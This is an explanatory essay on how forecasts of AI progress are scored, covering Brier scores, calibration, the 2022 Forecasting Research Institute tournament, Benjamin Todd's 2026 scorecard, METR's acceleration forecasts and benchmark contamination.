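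A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance isn't simply right or wrong when it happens, so scoring the forecast takes a rule that compares probabilities with outcomes. The most common is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0% or 100% scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

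In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which participants forecast when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Their scores are:

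- superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955
- experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

Both groups' scores are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have received. If AI had failed, both groups would have looked excellent, with scores of 0.0005 and 0.007.

Forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance and says so expects a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. If they say 10% instead, they expect a worse score, 0.25.

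One bad score proves little, because events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times. Researchers need many resolved questions to judge *calibration*, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were consistently too high or too low. Good calibration overall therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on a particular subject such as AI.

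### Why a singularity forecast has no score

Nobody can score a forecast of the singularity until the singularity happens or a stated deadline passes. Sarma and colleagues likewise point out in their review for RAND that no forecaster has a track record of predicting AGI, because it would be a one-time event and it hasn't happened.

Forecasts of whether AGI will ever arrive are even harder to score than forecasts of when. If it arrives, someone who gave it a 60% chance gets a Brier score of 0.16, and someone who was certain gets a perfect 0. If it never arrives, neither forecast is ever scored, because no one can rule out a later arrival. A forecaster who is certain that AGI will come some day therefore cannot get a bad score.

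A question with a deadline avoids this problem but may still reveal little. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he doesn't, both groups will score below 0.01, and the scores will hardly show which group understood AI better.

People therefore score forecasts of nearer milestones and hope that the best forecasters are also the most reliable about the final event. Sarma and colleagues warn that a person may be well calibrated on short, precise questions and badly calibrated on long, vague ones. AI researchers know the subject but have little practice at forecasting, superforecasters have the opposite problem, and nobody has evidence about how to weigh the two. (In the same passage, the review repeats Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts and non-experts gave indistinguishable dates, ten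 years after Katja Grace traced it to a misread column.)

As a partial test, the institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various existential risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. Participants' accuracy up to 2025 was therefore almost no help in choosing between high and low estimates of long-term risk. These estimates concerned catastrophe rather than AGI, but AGI forecasts pose a similar problem. The problem also applies to AI forecasters. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this skill declines on other kinds.

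The inference is easier to defend when the milestone is a step towards the final event. An intelligence explosion requires faster AI research, but not an Olympiad medal.

### The tournament of 2022

The tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions have resolved. Three of the resolved questions were about scores on AI benchmarks: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (knowledge) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

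| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each figure is the chance a forecaster gave to progress at least as fast as what happened, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures would average about 50% over many questions, not close to 100%, because progress would be faster than their median forecast about half the time. By that standard, the experts were somewhat too cautious and the superforecasters much too cautious. Anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to miss on all four questions, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones.

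The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' median was 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. A general tendency to underestimate new technology therefore can't explain their mistakes about AI.

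Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did much better than members of the public, but failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and assuming the current trend continues. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which favoured these rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

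### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. In the table below, FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematical problems whose answers a computer can check, LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming, and annualised revenue is the current rate of revenue expressed as a yearly total.

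| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
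| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most panellists about both benchmarks, but his forecasts were still far too low. By his count, three of his formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had given, and the other two were much too slow. Forecasters did better on the economy as a whole. Most, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now.

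The biggest surprise was in mathematics. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by the end of 2027. Levent Alpöge proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude in November 2026. If that counts as AI solving it, Todd's Brier score is 0.86. The median forecast among over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 was about 2054.

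The same belief can score much better with a longer deadline. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving such a problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. That forecast scores 0.16. If the yearly chance were constant over those 15 years, the same forecast would imply only about 12% by the end of 2027, and would score 0.78 on Todd's question.

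Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, because both double the number of problems solved.

Near the top of a scale, it helps to use odds instead of percentages. Epoch AI lists 2% as the best FrontierMath score at the start of its survey of forecasts for 2025, or one right answer for every 49 wrong. By the end of 2025 the score was about 40%, or two right for every three wrong, so the odds had risen about 33-fold. Another 33-fold rise in 2026 would have brought the score to 96%, close to the 94% that AI reached by September. But OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, had already scored 24%. Measured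 from there, the odds only roughly doubled during 2025, and the same rise again would have given 58%. The forecast is therefore either close or far too low, depending on whether the starting score includes o3.

The respondents to Epoch AI's survey, who looked only a year ahead, did well without any such correction. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of computer security.

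Todd found that company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and "only a little". He suggests that anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well. That error is small over six months, but if it grows in proportion to the time promised, a leader's promise of AGI in five years should be taken to mean five to 15 years.

### Forecasting an acceleration

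METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) covers a question closer to the intelligence explosion itself. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters whether AI would make as much progress in some two-year period before 2029 as it had made in the six years from 2018 through 2023. That would be three times the earlier pace.

METR measured progress by *effective compute*, which combines computing power with better methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its methods need half as much computing power for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. If effective compute grew tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, it grew a millionfold in all, and the question required the same increase in two years, or a thousandfold a year.

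The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought growth in physical computing power was unlikely to speed up much, and without that speed-up the target is harder to reach. If computing power and better methods had each contributed half of the earlier progress, and computing power kept growing at its old pace, methods would have to improve five times as fast as before for the overall rate of progress to triple.

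A year later, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. That would triple the 2018–2024 pace only if progress had already reached at least 1.5 times that pace between March 2024 and October 2025. This is plausible, because Epoch AI found that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. But METR measured one company's benchmark scores, not effective compute, and the faster pace must last for two years, ending no later than the end of 2028.

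The measurement so far favours the experts, who gave the threefold acceleration a higher probability than the superforecasters did. If it happens, the experts will score 0.64 and the superforecasters 0.85 (lower is better). If it doesn't, the experts will score 0.04 and the superforecasters 0.006.

METR also asked for probabilities assuming that AI had first outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved, from 20% to 20.5%. METR concludes that such a result would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration. The experts' small change is strange if automated research would cause the acceleration. They may have expected AI to reach that level anyway, or thought that a shortage of computing power would hold progress back even if it did. With only eight people, the small change may also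 depend on who happened to take part.

The experts and superforecasters could agree about the pace of AI research and still disagree about a singularity, because they remained far apart on what an acceleration would do to the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in one year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters disagreed about that and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme events.

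### Too early about AGI, too late about benchmarks

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers what it calls the "loudest" public predictions. Five had come due by September, and only one was true. The failures include claims that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The correct prediction was the Olympiad gold medal, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. A list of the loudest predictions will inevitably include many extreme ones, so it is weak evidence about forecasters in general. But this selection doesn't fully explain why predicted dates are too early, since volunteers who graded a long list of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, famous or not, judged most of them false.

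The timing of the scoring introduces another bias. Until AGI arrives, the only forecasts of its date that can be proved wrong are those that were too early. Scoring nearer milestones as AI reaches them has the opposite effect. Suppose forecasters expect AI to reach ten milestones in 2028, and it reaches five in 2026 and five in 2030. Anyone who scores the forecasts at the end of 2026 will find five that were too late and none that were too early, even though the forecasters had no bias.

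Todd's scorecard has this problem. Superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion for leading AI companies' revenue had proved too low by July, but nobody can say until the end of December whether his own median forecast of $225 billion was too high. Questions whose fixed dates have passed are better evidence. Of these, the benchmark questions from 2022 still show clear underestimation, and those from Epoch AI's survey show only a little.

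Differences between the targets matter too. A benchmark measures one kind of task, while human-level AI has to succeed at nearly all of them, so its date depends on whichever ability comes last. Sarma and colleagues note that a system better than people in 80% of fields might be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the other 20%. Even the same forecasters can be too high on one target and too low on another. *AI 2027* predicted faster technical progress than there has been, but it also predicted that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

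Some forecasts put AI advances too late because progress really did speed up. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate once he accepted that the faster trend would last. But accepting that trend hasn't solved the problem for everyone. In spring 2026, the institute's panel forecast a year-end time horizon that a model almost reached before the survey closed. A recent speed-up also can't explain why people in the 1960s expected human-level AI within a generation.

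The revenue figures also show how total revenue growth can accelerate even when no single company's growth does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company has revenue of $9 billion that triples every year, and another has $1 billion that grows tenfold, their total grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, because the faster company makes up a growing share of the total. Forecasting the next year would require knowing whether the faster company could keep up its pace at a much larger size.

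Benchmark scores may also rise without an improvement in the ability they are supposed to measure. MMLU was meant to stay difficult, but the best scores rose from about 43% in 2020 to 86% in 2023. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from MMLU questions 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the test during training. They also report that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. One participant in METR's pilot compared the effect to training pupils for an exam, which raises their marks without giving them skills they can use elsewhere.

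This would explain both errors, because forecasters who mistook high scores for general ability would expect AGI too early, while those who forecast the scores would be surprised by how fast they rose. The explanation fits office work fairly well, since the models with the highest scores still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its employees, but it doesn't fit mathematics. Todd had expected a larger gap between AI's performance on problems with known answers and its ability to produce new ideas, but AI went on to solve hundreds of open problems, whose solutions couldn't have been leaked because they didn't exist yet.

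### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Gordon Moore, whose observation about chips became Moore's law, called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knew that a company that didn't keep up with the law would fall behind its competitors. The American chip makers' association used the law as a baseline for its technology plans. This explains the steady progress in chips better than Kurzweil's comparison to gas molecules does.

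Sarma and colleagues expect AI forecasts to have similar effects. Predictions of rapid progress attract money and talent, which speed up progress, and pessimistic ones may reduce investment. Investment can bring a feasible technology forward by years but can't make an impossible one work, so an optimistic forecast affects when AGI arrives more than whether it can.

A warning may prevent the event it forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR an 80% chance of arriving in 2027, governments respond by slowing the research, and SAR doesn't arrive. The forecaster scores 0.64, much worse than someone who answered 50%, even if the forecast was sound and useful. The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so its forecast avoids that penalty. But if a slowdown happens, the forecast isn't scored, and nobody learns whether it was right about the technology.

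Forecasters also influence each other. Sarma and colleagues rate the general shift towards earlier dates as a highly robust signal, because surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved that way, but they rate any specific date as a weak signal. They also point out that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.
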